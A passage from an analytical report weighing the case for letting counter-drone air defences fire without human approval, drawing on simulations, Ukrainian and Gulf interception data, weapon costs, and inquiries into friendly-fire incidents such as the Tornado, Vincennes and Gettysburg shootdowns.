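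The proof assumes that Θ never falls below a fixed positive value, and the bound becomes very loose when that value is small. Pandey and Muniraj estimated an average Θ of 0.155 under normal conditions, which gives a bound of 22 rounds. When they raised the threshold for detection, their estimate fell to 0.001 and the bound rose to about 3,500. Yet the defenders kept every attacker out in 27 per cent of those runs, compared with 23 per cent under normal conditions. A base commander can therefore learn little from the bound about the likely result. It also doesn't guarantee that the defenders will catch the attackers before they reach the zone, which is the commander's main concern.

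The 23 per cent figure also gives context for the 85.6 per cent interception rate under uncertain sensing. If each of ten attackers has an independent 85.6 per cent chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all ten is 21 per cent. That might be a poor defence for a base where a single attacker that gets through could destroy an aircraft or a fuel store.

Pandey and Muniraj then removed parts of the method to see which mattered, running 100 simulated attacks for each version. The full version prevented a breach in 23 per cent of attacks. Replacing the Hungarian method, an optimisation method from 1955, with a simple greedy rule cut that to 7 per cent, so the optimisation helped. Ranking attackers by time alone gave 26 per cent, as did leaving out the network scores. The difference between 23 and 26 per cent is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the elaborate risk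 scores helped.

### What the simulations leave out

Every object in both simulations is an attacker. There are no birds, airliners or friendly drones, so the software cannot fire on something harmless, which is what worries people most about automatic fire. Palmas leaves decoys and gaps in detection to future work. His drones follow preset paths and do not react to the defence. Pandey and Muniraj tried several kinds of attacker movement, including weaving and random flight, but gave the defenders a top speed at least three times the attackers'.

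Real weapons also jam, run out of ammunition and drop debris on whatever is below. A simulation can include such problems if its designers know how often they occur, but it cannot include tactics that an enemy has yet to invent. A program trained for 80 million steps against one kind of attack may do badly against another. Simulations are still useful for comparing methods under the same conditions and ruling out bad ones, but only tests against real drones can show that a method works well.

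### Aiming and steering

A gun has to aim where the drone will be when the bullet arrives. If a bullet averages 1,000 metres a second and the drone is 500 metres away, the bullet takes half a second to get there. A drone crossing at 20 metres a second moves 10 metres in that time, so the gun must aim 10 metres ahead. Computers have done this calculation for anti-aircraft guns since the Second World War.

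Unpredictable movement is harder to counter. If the drone swerves just after the shot with an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, it will be 1.25 metres from the predicted point half a second later, which is enough for the shot to miss a small quadcopter. At 250 metres, the error would be only about 30 centimetres. No software can eliminate this error, because the drone's pilot or program may not decide to turn until after the gun fires. Guns compensate by firing bursts, or shells that explode near the target.

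An interceptor can correct its course on the way. If the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are going to collide. Guided missiles have long used a rule based on this, called proportional navigation:

turn rate = N × rate at which the direction to the target changes

N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. Neither this rule nor the calculation for the gun needs machine learning. A trained program can help by finding the drone in a camera image and tracking it against a background of trees or buildings.

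Some companies now sell turrets that combine such a program with a gun. The Pentagon is testing one called Edda against drone swarms, according to Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* (2026). Its suppliers, Spotter Global and 9 Mothers, designed it to stop fast, coordinated drones that emit no radio signals, and claim it can engage a drone for as little as $7. The chief executive of 9 Mothers said the turret had completed "a large number" of tests but that he could not disclose details.

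These claims come from the suppliers, without independent results to support them. The Pentagon's tests show that it is interested in the turret but don't establish that the turret works. The $7 figure is hard to interpret without a hit rate, because if the turret hits only half the drones it engages, each one it stops costs $14. A convincing test would report how many drones attacked, how many got through, the weather, and how often the turret aimed at something that was not a drone.

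### Which functions need machine learning?

| Function | Usual methods | Need for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Making tracks | Prediction, matching, weighted averages | Low, except to find objects in images or sound |
| Identifying objects | Rules about speed and path, trained classifiers | Often high for small drones |
| Ranking threats | Formulas, learned policies | Low |
| Assigning weapons | Optimisation and quick approximations | Low |
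| Aiming and steering | Ballistics, proportional navigation | Low, except to follow a drone on camera |

Few people object to automating any of these functions while a person still decides whether to fire. The Phalanx gun has combined most of them since 1980, including the calculation of how far ahead of a missile to aim.

The table bears on step 3 of the case for autonomous defence, the claim that machines can keep up and that their mistakes will be rare enough to tolerate. Software can keep up largely because it relies on optimisation and ballistics, which engineers understand well. Whether its mistakes are rare enough depends mostly on identification. Identifying small drones often requires machine learning, and an enemy has a strong incentive to send something the classifier was not trained on. A defence could therefore fully automate assignment and aiming but still need a person, or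 a strict limit on where and when it may fire, because it may misidentify its targets.

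## What has stopped mass drone attacks in practice?

Step 4 of the argument for autonomous defence is that no other remedy is enough. In spring 2026 Ukraine reported stopping about nine in ten of the long-range drones that Russia launched, and early in the Iran war the United Arab Emirates reported a slightly higher rate. Both countries used a mixture of weapons, and both had problems that faster decisions would not have solved, such as running short of missiles.

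### Ukraine's record

The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation, helps publish a monthly monitor of the air war that draws on Ukrainian Air Force reports. The table gives the monitor's figures for long-range drones, except for the March launch total, which comes from the defence ministry. The launch totals for January and February are estimates calculated from the other two columns.

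| Month | Drones launched | Share intercepted | Not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | 987 |
| January 2026 | about 4,400 | 83% | 751 |
| February 2026 | about 5,100 | 87% | 658 |
| March 2026 | 6,463 | 90% | 671 |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 89% | 722 |

Russia launched 28 per cent more drones at Ukraine in April than in December, but 27 per cent fewer got through. The interception rate was still high in June, at 90 per cent for Shahed-type drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* (2026).

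Larger attacks did not lower the share of drones that Ukraine stopped. On four nights in February Russia sent around 400 drones, and each time Ukraine stopped at least 89 per cent, more than its average for the month. On 24 March Russia launched nearly 1,000 drones in a day, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Ukraine stopped 94.6 per cent of the targets.

Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI*, counts 948 drones in 24 hours on 23 and 24 March. They flew to many places, arriving on average once every 91 seconds across a country with many crews. One crew facing twenty drones in 45 seconds has a much harder task. A national average can hide a site that such an attack overwhelmed, so it does not show that saturation is a minor problem.

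By February interceptor drones accounted for about a third of the drones Ukraine stopped. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, has said that their share doubled in four months while deliveries rose 2.6 times. Ukrinform reported his remarks under a misleading title, *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*, but the overall rate rose much less. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that crews with guns on trucks form the first line against Shaheds, and that Ukraine saves its long-range missiles for faster threats and for drones heading towards critical sites.

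Ukraine probably achieved most of this without autonomous weapons. But Welsch lists semi-autonomous turrets, and interceptor drones that steer themselves in the final approach to a target, among the innovations under discussion that could help Ukraine further.

### How far to trust the figures

Ukraine's government is reporting on its own performance and has an interest in reassuring the public, but it also admits to very poor results, such as intercepting only 17 per cent of ballistic missiles in April. The damage on the ground provides a rough check on its figures. Welsch counts 595 targets hit in April, when 722 drones got through.

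The details are less certain. The ministry's totals for March imply that 630 drones got through, while Welsch counts 671. The ministry's total for the record day combines targets "neutralized or forced down", so it doesn't show how many drones the defenders shot down and how many they jammed.

Decoys make the interception rate harder to interpret. In December, 3,065 of the 5,131 drones were strike drones and the rest were decoys (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). In April, about 65 per cent were Shaheds, or roughly 4,280. If every drone that got through was a Shahed, Ukraine stopped only 83 per cent of the Shaheds. It probably stopped between 83 and 89 per cent of them, unless decoys get through more often than armed drones.

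### The Iran war

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at countries across the Gulf. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) describes drones as the backbone of the campaign, letting Iran save its better missiles for selected targets. The UAE detected 541 drones in roughly the first two days (Butterworth-Hayes, *Iran's Shahed retaliatory drone attacks raise new C-UAS questions for defence planners*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post (2026) put the total for the Gulf states at over 3,000.

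At a briefing early in the war, a UAE military spokesman said the country had tracked 812 drones and brought down 755, or 93 per cent, while 57 landed on its territory (The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE intercepts 186 ballistic missiles and 812 drones amid Iranian attacks*). Later totals are less informative because they count drones "engaged", or fired at, rather than drones stopped. That count had reached 2,260 by 4 May, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defence systems engage 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles* (2026).

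Independent estimates depend heavily on such statements. AGSI, a Washington institute for Gulf studies, puts the interception rate for Iranian drones and missiles at over 90 per cent. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* also describes the rate as high, but relies on reports from two Gulf states. These rates don't separate the work of aircraft, missiles, guns and jammers.

A high interception rate did not prevent serious harm. JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank focused on American and Israeli security, found that Iran's drones were far harder to detect and defeat than its missiles and scored more than twice as many hits. Iran's attacks on energy sites and shipping raised oil prices and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz.

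### American forces in Iraq, Syria, Jordan and the Red Sea

The clearest test of having a person approve each target came earlier, between October 2023 and February 2024, when an American brigade guarding eight bases in the Middle East shot down 93 of about 115 drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the soldiers, most of whom were not air-defence specialists, took between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect, identify and engage each drone manually.

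However, the attacks were small. Drones usually came one or two at a time, and the largest attack was five Shaheds arriving 15 minutes apart. The brigade's record shows that people can approve each engagement when they have time between drones.

In the Red Sea, American ships and aircraft shot down an estimated 480 drones launched by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, between November 2023 and January 2025. No Houthi attack directly damaged an American warship. But the Navy fired 240 large missiles at drones and incoming missiles, which cost over a billion dollars, and its secretary called the remaining stocks "dangerously low".

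### How each remedy works and where it fails

A gun needs a high rate of fire to hit small drones. The land-based version of the Phalanx fires at least 3,000 rounds a minute. The 30-millimetre cannon on one of the Army's newer air-defence vehicles fires 200, which Pettyjohn and Campbell consider too slow. But the Phalanx reaches only about two kilometres, so every site needs its own guns.

Missiles reach much further, which gives the crew time for a second attempt if the first fails, but they are expensive and slow to make. Some home in on heat, which works poorly against small electric drones.

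An interceptor drone costs much less than a missile but is not much faster than its target. If an interceptor flying at 80 metres a second starts 3 kilometres behind a Shahed flying at 50, it needs 100 seconds and 8 kilometres to catch up. A missile flying at 800 metres a second would take 4 seconds. The interceptor's crew therefore has to predict the Shahed's route and launch from ahead of it. Welsch notes that even a small error in the prediction can cause a miss. If the target is a jet-powered drone flying at 150 metres a second, the interceptor cannot catch it from behind.

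Russia has also armed some Shaheds with air-to-air missiles to attack Ukraine's airborne defenders, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. These missiles are probably a bigger danger to crewed aircraft than to interceptor drones, which are cheap enough for Ukraine to lose.

Jamming fails against drones that need no outside signal. The drones that attacked the American bases navigated by measuring their own movements. More advanced radios can switch frequencies to evade a jammer. A jammer's transmissions can also reveal its position.

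A laser that needs five seconds for each drone, including the time to turn to the next target, can stop at most four if the drones are within range for 20 seconds. Dust, humidity and bad weather weaken the beam. In 2024 the US Army sent four 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East, where soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective.

Nets and shelters work without anyone deciding whether to fire. A net can catch a drone before it explodes against a vehicle, but offers limited protection if the drone drops a bomb or carries a timed fuse. A concrete shelter protects aircraft only while they are inside. People also need enough warning to reach shelter.

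Attacking the launch sites stops drones before they fly. In March 2025 the United States greatly intensified its bombing in Yemen, and within a month its military reported 55 per cent fewer Houthi drone strikes. The bombing lasted about seven weeks and hit more than 1,000 targets before the two sides agreed to a ceasefire. But this means attacking another country's territory, and a crew can launch long-range drones from a truck and drive away. The militias that attacked the American bases launched from hundreds of miles away, beyond the range of the bases' sensors.

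### High-power microwaves

A high-power microwave weapon sends out an intense burst of radio energy that creates voltages in a drone's wires and circuits, disrupting or destroying its electronics. Because microwaves attack the circuits directly instead of blocking a signal the drone needs, as a jammer does, they can also stop a drone with no radio link. Focus.ua's *Армія США показала мікрохвильову гармату ThinKom проти дронів*, a Ukrainian report, describes video from the American company Epirus in which its Leonidas weapon brings down a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable in a second or two, but the video shows only one drone at a time.

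The best-known test against a group took place at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on 26 August 2025. Epirus (2025) says Leonidas disabled all 61 drones that flew. They took part in five scenarios:

- two groups of three drones from opposite directions, which the weapon stopped one group after the other;
- two drones close together, of which it stopped only the one that a spectator chose, and then the other;
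- one drone, which it dropped inside a chosen safe area;
- three drones at different distances, which it stopped together;
- 49 drones of two types, which it stopped with one pulse.

Leonidas's result is impressive, but it amounts to seven successes in seven engagements rather than 61 separate tests, because the outcome for all 49 drones in the last scenario depended on the same pulse. A weapon with a true success rate of only 65 per cent per engagement would succeed in all seven about one time in twenty.

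Epirus also acknowledges that it held the demonstration within the site's range limits and arranged it to suit the spectators. Axios said it was the only news organisation invited, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus’ Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst*. Epirus tested its 2022 model and expects the newer one to have more than twice the range.

British soldiers have tested a similar weapon, built by a Thales-led consortium, at a range in Wales. It stopped more than 100 drones across the trials. In one engagement it stopped two swarms of eight drones, according to The Next Web's *UK unleashes drone-zapping microwave weapon amid defence tech drive* (2025). It reaches up to one kilometre, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *British Army test radiofrequency weapon on drones for the first time* estimates that the energy for each shot costs less than 10 pence. Britain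 was not buying the weapon for its forces at the time of the swarm trial, according to TWZ's *British High-Power Microwave Weapon Successfully Tested Against Drone Swarms*.

Microwave weapons matter to the argument for autonomous defence because one decision to fire can cover many drones. If the base in the twenty-drone example had a microwave weapon with a range of one kilometre, the officer could approve firing on the whole raid before the drones came within range, as with a gun of the same range. Removing the officer would therefore not stop any more drones.

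The number of pulses the crew needs depends on the width of the beam. A beam that spreads by 10 degrees is about 175 metres wide at one kilometre and 35 metres wide at 200 metres. Twenty drones side by side, 20 metres apart, form a line 380 metres long. Covering that line would take three pulses at one kilometre and eleven at 200 metres. Each drone would receive 25 times as much energy at 200 metres, so a crew that fires early catches more drones in each pulse but is less likely to disable them.

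In the surprise attack from 600 metres, an autonomous gun stops only three of the twenty drones, but an autonomous microwave weapon might stop most of them, so autonomy is more useful with microwaves. A mistake is also more harmful, because the same pulse could disable a friendly drone or damage a helicopter behind the attackers.

Pettyjohn and Campbell think microwaves are the most promising weapon against swarms but warn against relying on them alone. A microwave weapon reaches a few kilometres at most, so if it fails, there may be no time to try anything else. An airbase would need several. China is also likely to shield some drones against microwaves. Microwave weapons have the clearest advantage against small drones of up to about 25 kilograms, which are much lighter than a Shahed.

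American commanders will soon have better evidence. In October 2026 the Pentagon chose Leonidas and three lasers for a pilot programme at bases in the United States, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Systems Selected for JIATF 401 Directed-Energy Counter-Drone Pilot Program*. The Czech report *49 dronů, jediný pulz* (Centrum.cz, 2026) says the programme will last a year and examine maintenance and full cost as well as performance.

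### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio compares what the defender spends to stop one drone with what the drone cost:

cost-exchange ratio = price of one attempt ÷ (chance of success × price of the drone)

A value above 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker. Estimates of a Shahed's cost range from $20,000 to $50,000, so the table assumes $35,000. The chances of success are also assumptions. The American prices come from Pettyjohn and Campbell. The gun's price is for a three-second burst at 4,500 rounds a minute and $80 a round.

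| Weapon | Price of one attempt | Assumed chance of success | Cost per drone stopped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | $2,000 | 50% | $4,000 | 0.11 |
| 20-millimetre gun | $18,000 | 70% | $25,700 | 0.73 |
| Guided rocket (APKWS II) | $24,900 | 70% | $35,600 | 1.02 |
| Coyote interceptor | $126,500 | 80% | $158,100 | 4.5 |
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4,187,000 | 90% | $4,652,000 | 133 |

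The interceptor drone's price of $2,000 is the least certain. It is the top of the range of $400 to $2,000 given in Robotics Press' *Ukraine’s Counter-UAS Kill Rate Doubles to 33,000 Monthly* (2026), a weak source. The 33,000 in the title is the number of drones destroyed in March. That is about five times the number of long-range drones Russia launched, so it must include small drones at the front. But even if the interceptor's price were $10,000, its ratio would be only 0.57.

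Francesco Schiavi of the Middle East Institute Switzerland told Military Times (2026) that Gulf defenders may have spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones. At that ratio, defending against a $35,000 Shahed would cost between $700,000 and $980,000. He and another expert urged the Gulf states to buy more jammers, guns and other cheap defences.

The cost ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. Firing a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone makes sense if the drone is about to hit a warship and nothing cheaper can stop it. The ratio matters more over a long war, when the attacker can replace the drones faster than the defender can replace the missiles. Decoys also raise the cost of stopping each armed drone, by about half if 35 per cent of the drones are decoys and the crew has to shoot at all of them.

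Microwave weapons cost little per shot but are expensive to buy. In July 2025 Epirus announced a contract worth about $43.6 million that includes two systems, or at most $22 million each. A system at that price would have to stop more than 600 drones worth $35,000 each before their total value exceeded its purchase price.

### The CNAS study

In *Countering the Swarm*, a study for CNAS, Pettyjohn and Campbell asked whether the American military was buying the right defences and was ready for a war with China. They examined Pentagon budgets from 2015 to 2025, studied the fighting in the Middle East, and ran a wargame about Taiwan.

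They found that the Pentagon had spent heavily, but often on the wrong things. Spending on weapons that could be used against drones passed $11 billion in 2018, but much of it went to Patriots and other expensive missile defences. The armed forces also spent $3.3 billion on lasers and microwaves over ten years without making any of them fully operational. The Army began to invest in microwaves only in 2022 and has spent about $80 million on them, compared with roughly $1.7 billion on lasers and microwaves together since 2015.

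The Coyote interceptor was the brigade's most reliable weapon in the Middle East, but the Army bought only 375 in 2022 and 2023. Russia launched an average of 219 long-range drones a day in April 2026. At that rate, all 375 Coyotes would have been used up in less than two days, even if every one had hit.

The wargame was set on the 42nd day of an imagined war, when both sides had used most of their best missiles. Three teams planned the defence of American forces on the Japanese island of Yonaguni and at airbases on Mindanao in the Philippines. They faced six Chinese attacks, which ranged from small groups of drones on pre-set routes to a swarm of about 220.

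Yonaguni is so small that its defences could support each other, and the players had ample means to stop the first two attacks there. On Mindanao the bases were about 100 miles apart, and there weren't enough defences to cover them all. The organisers scripted the Chinese attacks and gave both sides equipment they might have in the near future, so the exercise could expose gaps in a plan but not predict interception rates.

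Pettyjohn and Campbell want more automation. They write that the current "sequential, manual, one-at-a-time process" will fail against larger attacks, and they want AI to combine sensor data, identify threats and help choose weapons. But only one of their nine main recommendations is about AI. The others include better training, more realistic tests, larger stocks of interceptors, and microwave weapons. They do not specifically ask for weapons that fire without a person's approval, and a commander could adopt most of their proposals while still requiring a person to approve the response to each raid.

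### Decisions, ammunition, sensors and training

Slow decisions have let some drones through. When two drones attacked al-Tanf, an American base in Syria, in October 2023, the rules required the crew to identify each one visually before firing. This took too long, and the first drone hit the base. Crews in the region later changed the rule to count an object as hostile if it was in airspace closed to American aircraft and flying towards the base in the way a known drone would. This gave them more time, and a person still decided whether to fire, but it increased the risk of firing at the wrong thing.

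Some of the delay came from bad software rather than the decision itself. Crews sometimes had to go through as many as 14 menus and clicks to fire an interceptor.

In many cases the sensors were a bigger problem. Most of the brigade's radars reached only four miles, which a Shahed covers in about two minutes. The best reached twelve miles, giving more than six minutes' warning. Defenders at Al-Asad airbase in Iraq had the longer-range radars and flat ground around them, and stopped 39 drones in a row. In the Gulf, Iranian attacks weakened the network of radars and other warning equipment. FPRI's *Lessons Learned from the American Defense of Israel* (2025) called for links that would let any weapon use data from any sensor.

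A drone can be detected and still get through if nobody recognises it. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The radar had detected it, but according to the official investigation, the crew thought it was too far away, too slow, or perhaps birds or rubbish. Software or better training might have prevented this, although a program that filtered out slow objects could have missed the drone too.

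Faster decisions by autonomous systems cannot make up for a shortage of missiles. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from an average of 37 per cent in early 2026 to 17 per cent in April. Welsch thinks this was probably because the Iran war had used up so many Patriot missiles.

We can't calculate precisely how much of the shortfall comes from slow decisions. The known failures suggest that it is a minority, and that ammunition and sensors matter more. But the best-documented crews never faced twenty drones at once, so their record may understate how much slow decisions would matter in a large attack on one site.

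Step 4 is false as a general claim, because Ukraine has substantially reduced the number of drones that get through by adding cheap interceptors and improving its other defences. The step is much more plausible for a base that has little warning, faces many drones at once and can engage them only one by one. Until such a base has more guns and earlier warning, letting its weapons fire without waiting for approval may be the quickest way to improve its defence.

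## How do automatic air defences go wrong?

Letting weapons fire without waiting for approval helps a base only if they rarely fire at the wrong thing. Step 3 of the argument is that machines will make few enough mistakes to tolerate. Armed forces have used automatic and semi-automatic air defences for more than forty years, and official inquiries have traced some of these systems' worst mistakes minute by minute.

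### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx carries two radars on the same mount as its gun. One searches the sky, and the other tracks both the target and the gun's bullets, so the computer can measure how far they miss and correct the aim while the gun is firing. The computer picks targets by fixed rules, mainly about an object's speed and course.

The crew sets the mode at a control panel. In manual mode the gun finds and tracks a target but fires only when an operator presses the firing button. In automatic mode it fires without that step, though an operator can order it to hold fire. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's two-kilometre range in under seven seconds. A captain who wants protection against a surprise missile therefore has to switch to automatic before anything appears, and keep friendly aircraft out of the way.

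Automatic defences that select targets by their movement can fire at the wrong object. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri released a cloud of radar-reflecting chaff to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Some of its bullets hit the Missouri.

### Two modes of the Patriot

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked for over 35 years on the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

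Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode, but in 1991 they used it against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles because the missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each engagement.

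Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent, though there were already reasons for caution. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts at least 60 false alarms about Scud attacks in that war, in addition to the times when Patriots detected targets that weren't there.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this happened.

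The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on its radar. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The descending Tornado's flight path met these criteria, so the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

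The battery also sent the Tornado an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The coalition used a second, simpler code as a backup, but nobody had loaded it into the battery.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not practised recognising false alarms. This crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider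 air picture, so they had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against when they decided to fire.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry's longer list of causes is more useful because some transponders will always fail, and narrower criteria or a better-informed crew could have saved the aircraft even without a working one.

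### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, he writes, electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Near its target, the missile switched on its own seeker and found an American F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. It killed the pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

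US Central Command gave a different account, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises. Two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each report made the others seem more believable, and the command centre ordered two launches.

The two versions point to different weaknesses. In Hawley's, an officer unknowingly removed the last safeguard because one switch both prepared a launcher and allowed it to fire. In Central Command's, people approved the shot because several reports agreed. Agreement between two batteries is weak evidence if both use the same type of radar and the same rules, since both can misidentify the same jet.

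An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley disagreed, calling this hindsight. Being able to stop a weapon is of little use if the operator has only a few seconds and no reason to think it has made a mistake.

### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation had been "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, and there were many friendly aircraft in the sky. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the batteries shared too little information with other units. The board wanted commanders to fix both problems and give operators more control.

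The Air Force acted faster, and after the second shooting it barred Patriot crews from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

The Army later added more oversight of each decision to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley still saw similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer than before, and the Army moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

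### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar, computers and missiles. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the system's recordings with the crew's testimony and found that the recorded data were sound.

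The Vincennes was fighting small Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship's radar detected the airliner about 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away, and an operator checked its IFF signal. His equipment picked up replies from a set distance, which did not adjust as the aircraft moved. He left it set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds, received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used, and announced an F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, since the airliner was sending only a civilian code.

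The ship broadcast repeated warnings on distress frequencies, but the airliner's pilot was busy with take-off and air traffic control and probably wasn't listening. Captain Will Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but held off, partly because it was not using a targeting radar.

At about 15 nautical miles, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The recordings show that it climbed the whole time. The captain's large screens could not display altitude. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his own small readout but passed on the false report without checking. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship heeled over in a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other. Rogers fired about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the aircraft. Two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

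Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator had unconsciously fitted what he saw to what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the Vincennes crew's errors had been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 report, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". It had left a military airfield during a battle, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. A program that took altitude into account might have spared Flight 655, but one that fired at any unidentified aircraft that approached without answering warnings would have shot it down even with perfect data. The case is good evidence that people misread accurate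 data under stress, but not that a machine would have decided better.

The investigators recommended modest technical changes. They wanted the option of showing altitude on the large screens and suggested studying an identification friend or foe (IFF) setting that follows the aircraft. They also recommended that crews practise with target drones that behave like airliners.

### The Gettysburg

In December 2024 another American cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. The cruiser had arrived in the region only days earlier, and the Houthis had tried to attack American ships there more than 200 times since October 2023.

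Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes what a Navy inquiry found. For weeks, the IFF equipment had been breaking down and the data link that shared positions between ships and aircraft had been unreliable. On the night of the shooting, the link failed for about three hours. The Gettysburg's crew believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, and they marked two returning jets as unknown. Someone then mistook a jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.

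The ship fired two missiles within about a minute. One destroyed a jet just after its crew of two had ejected. The other followed a second jet, passed one or two plane-lengths behind it, and exploded in the water. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the watch officer responsible gave the order to cease fire.

Both machines and people contributed to this failure. The link was broken and the IFF was faulty, the crew went on trusting them, and the captain had lost track of what was happening around the ship. The U.S. Navy summary of the causes lists only human failings: too little joint training, too little cohesion in the group, and nobody on the cruiser who challenged the mistake forcefully enough. Better training would surely have helped, but the Defense Science Board had asked for better IFF and better sharing of information almost twenty years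 earlier, and a crew with both would have had far fewer chances to make a mistake.

### How often a small error rate produces a mistake

These cases are rare, and a good system will classify nearly every aircraft correctly. The trouble is that a defence in a busy area sees many friendly aircraft for every enemy one. Suppose a base tracks 500 friendly or civil aircraft a day and its software wrongly classifies 0.1 per cent of them as hostile:

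wrong engagements per day = 500 × 0.001 = 0.5

If the defence fires at everything it classifies as hostile and nobody checks, it will fire at the wrong aircraft once every two days on average. If an officer catches nine in ten of these mistakes, that falls to once every 20 days. An officer with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, might catch far fewer. To make only one mistake in ten years without a human check, the software could misclassify only one aircraft in 1.8 million.

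Real systems can have error rates well below 0.1 per cent. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights during 30 days of the Iraq war. At 0.1 per cent, Patriots would have fired at 41 friendly aircraft. They shot down two, or one for every 20,500 flights. At that rate, the base would make a mistake every 41 days.

Even this may be too pessimistic, because one flight could pass several of the 60 or so Patriot batteries, and each could misidentify it. The board put the number of possible sightings in the millions. If there were two million, the error rate was one in a million, and a base with 500 sightings a day would make a mistake about every five and a half years. But the Patriots had to distinguish missiles from aircraft, which differ more clearly than small attack drones and friendly drones do. And in the Tornado case, at least, a crew had a chance to correct the computer.

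Despite this low error rate, two of the Patriots' eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The share was high because there were only nine enemy missiles to engage.

An automatic system may also repeat its mistakes. If an airliner's normal descent matches the software's profile of an attack, the next flight on that route may match it too. Engineers can find such errors by running the software on recorded traffic with the weapons disconnected. Errors caused by a broken transponder or a new type of friendly drone are harder to find in advance.

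### Why the setting changes the cost

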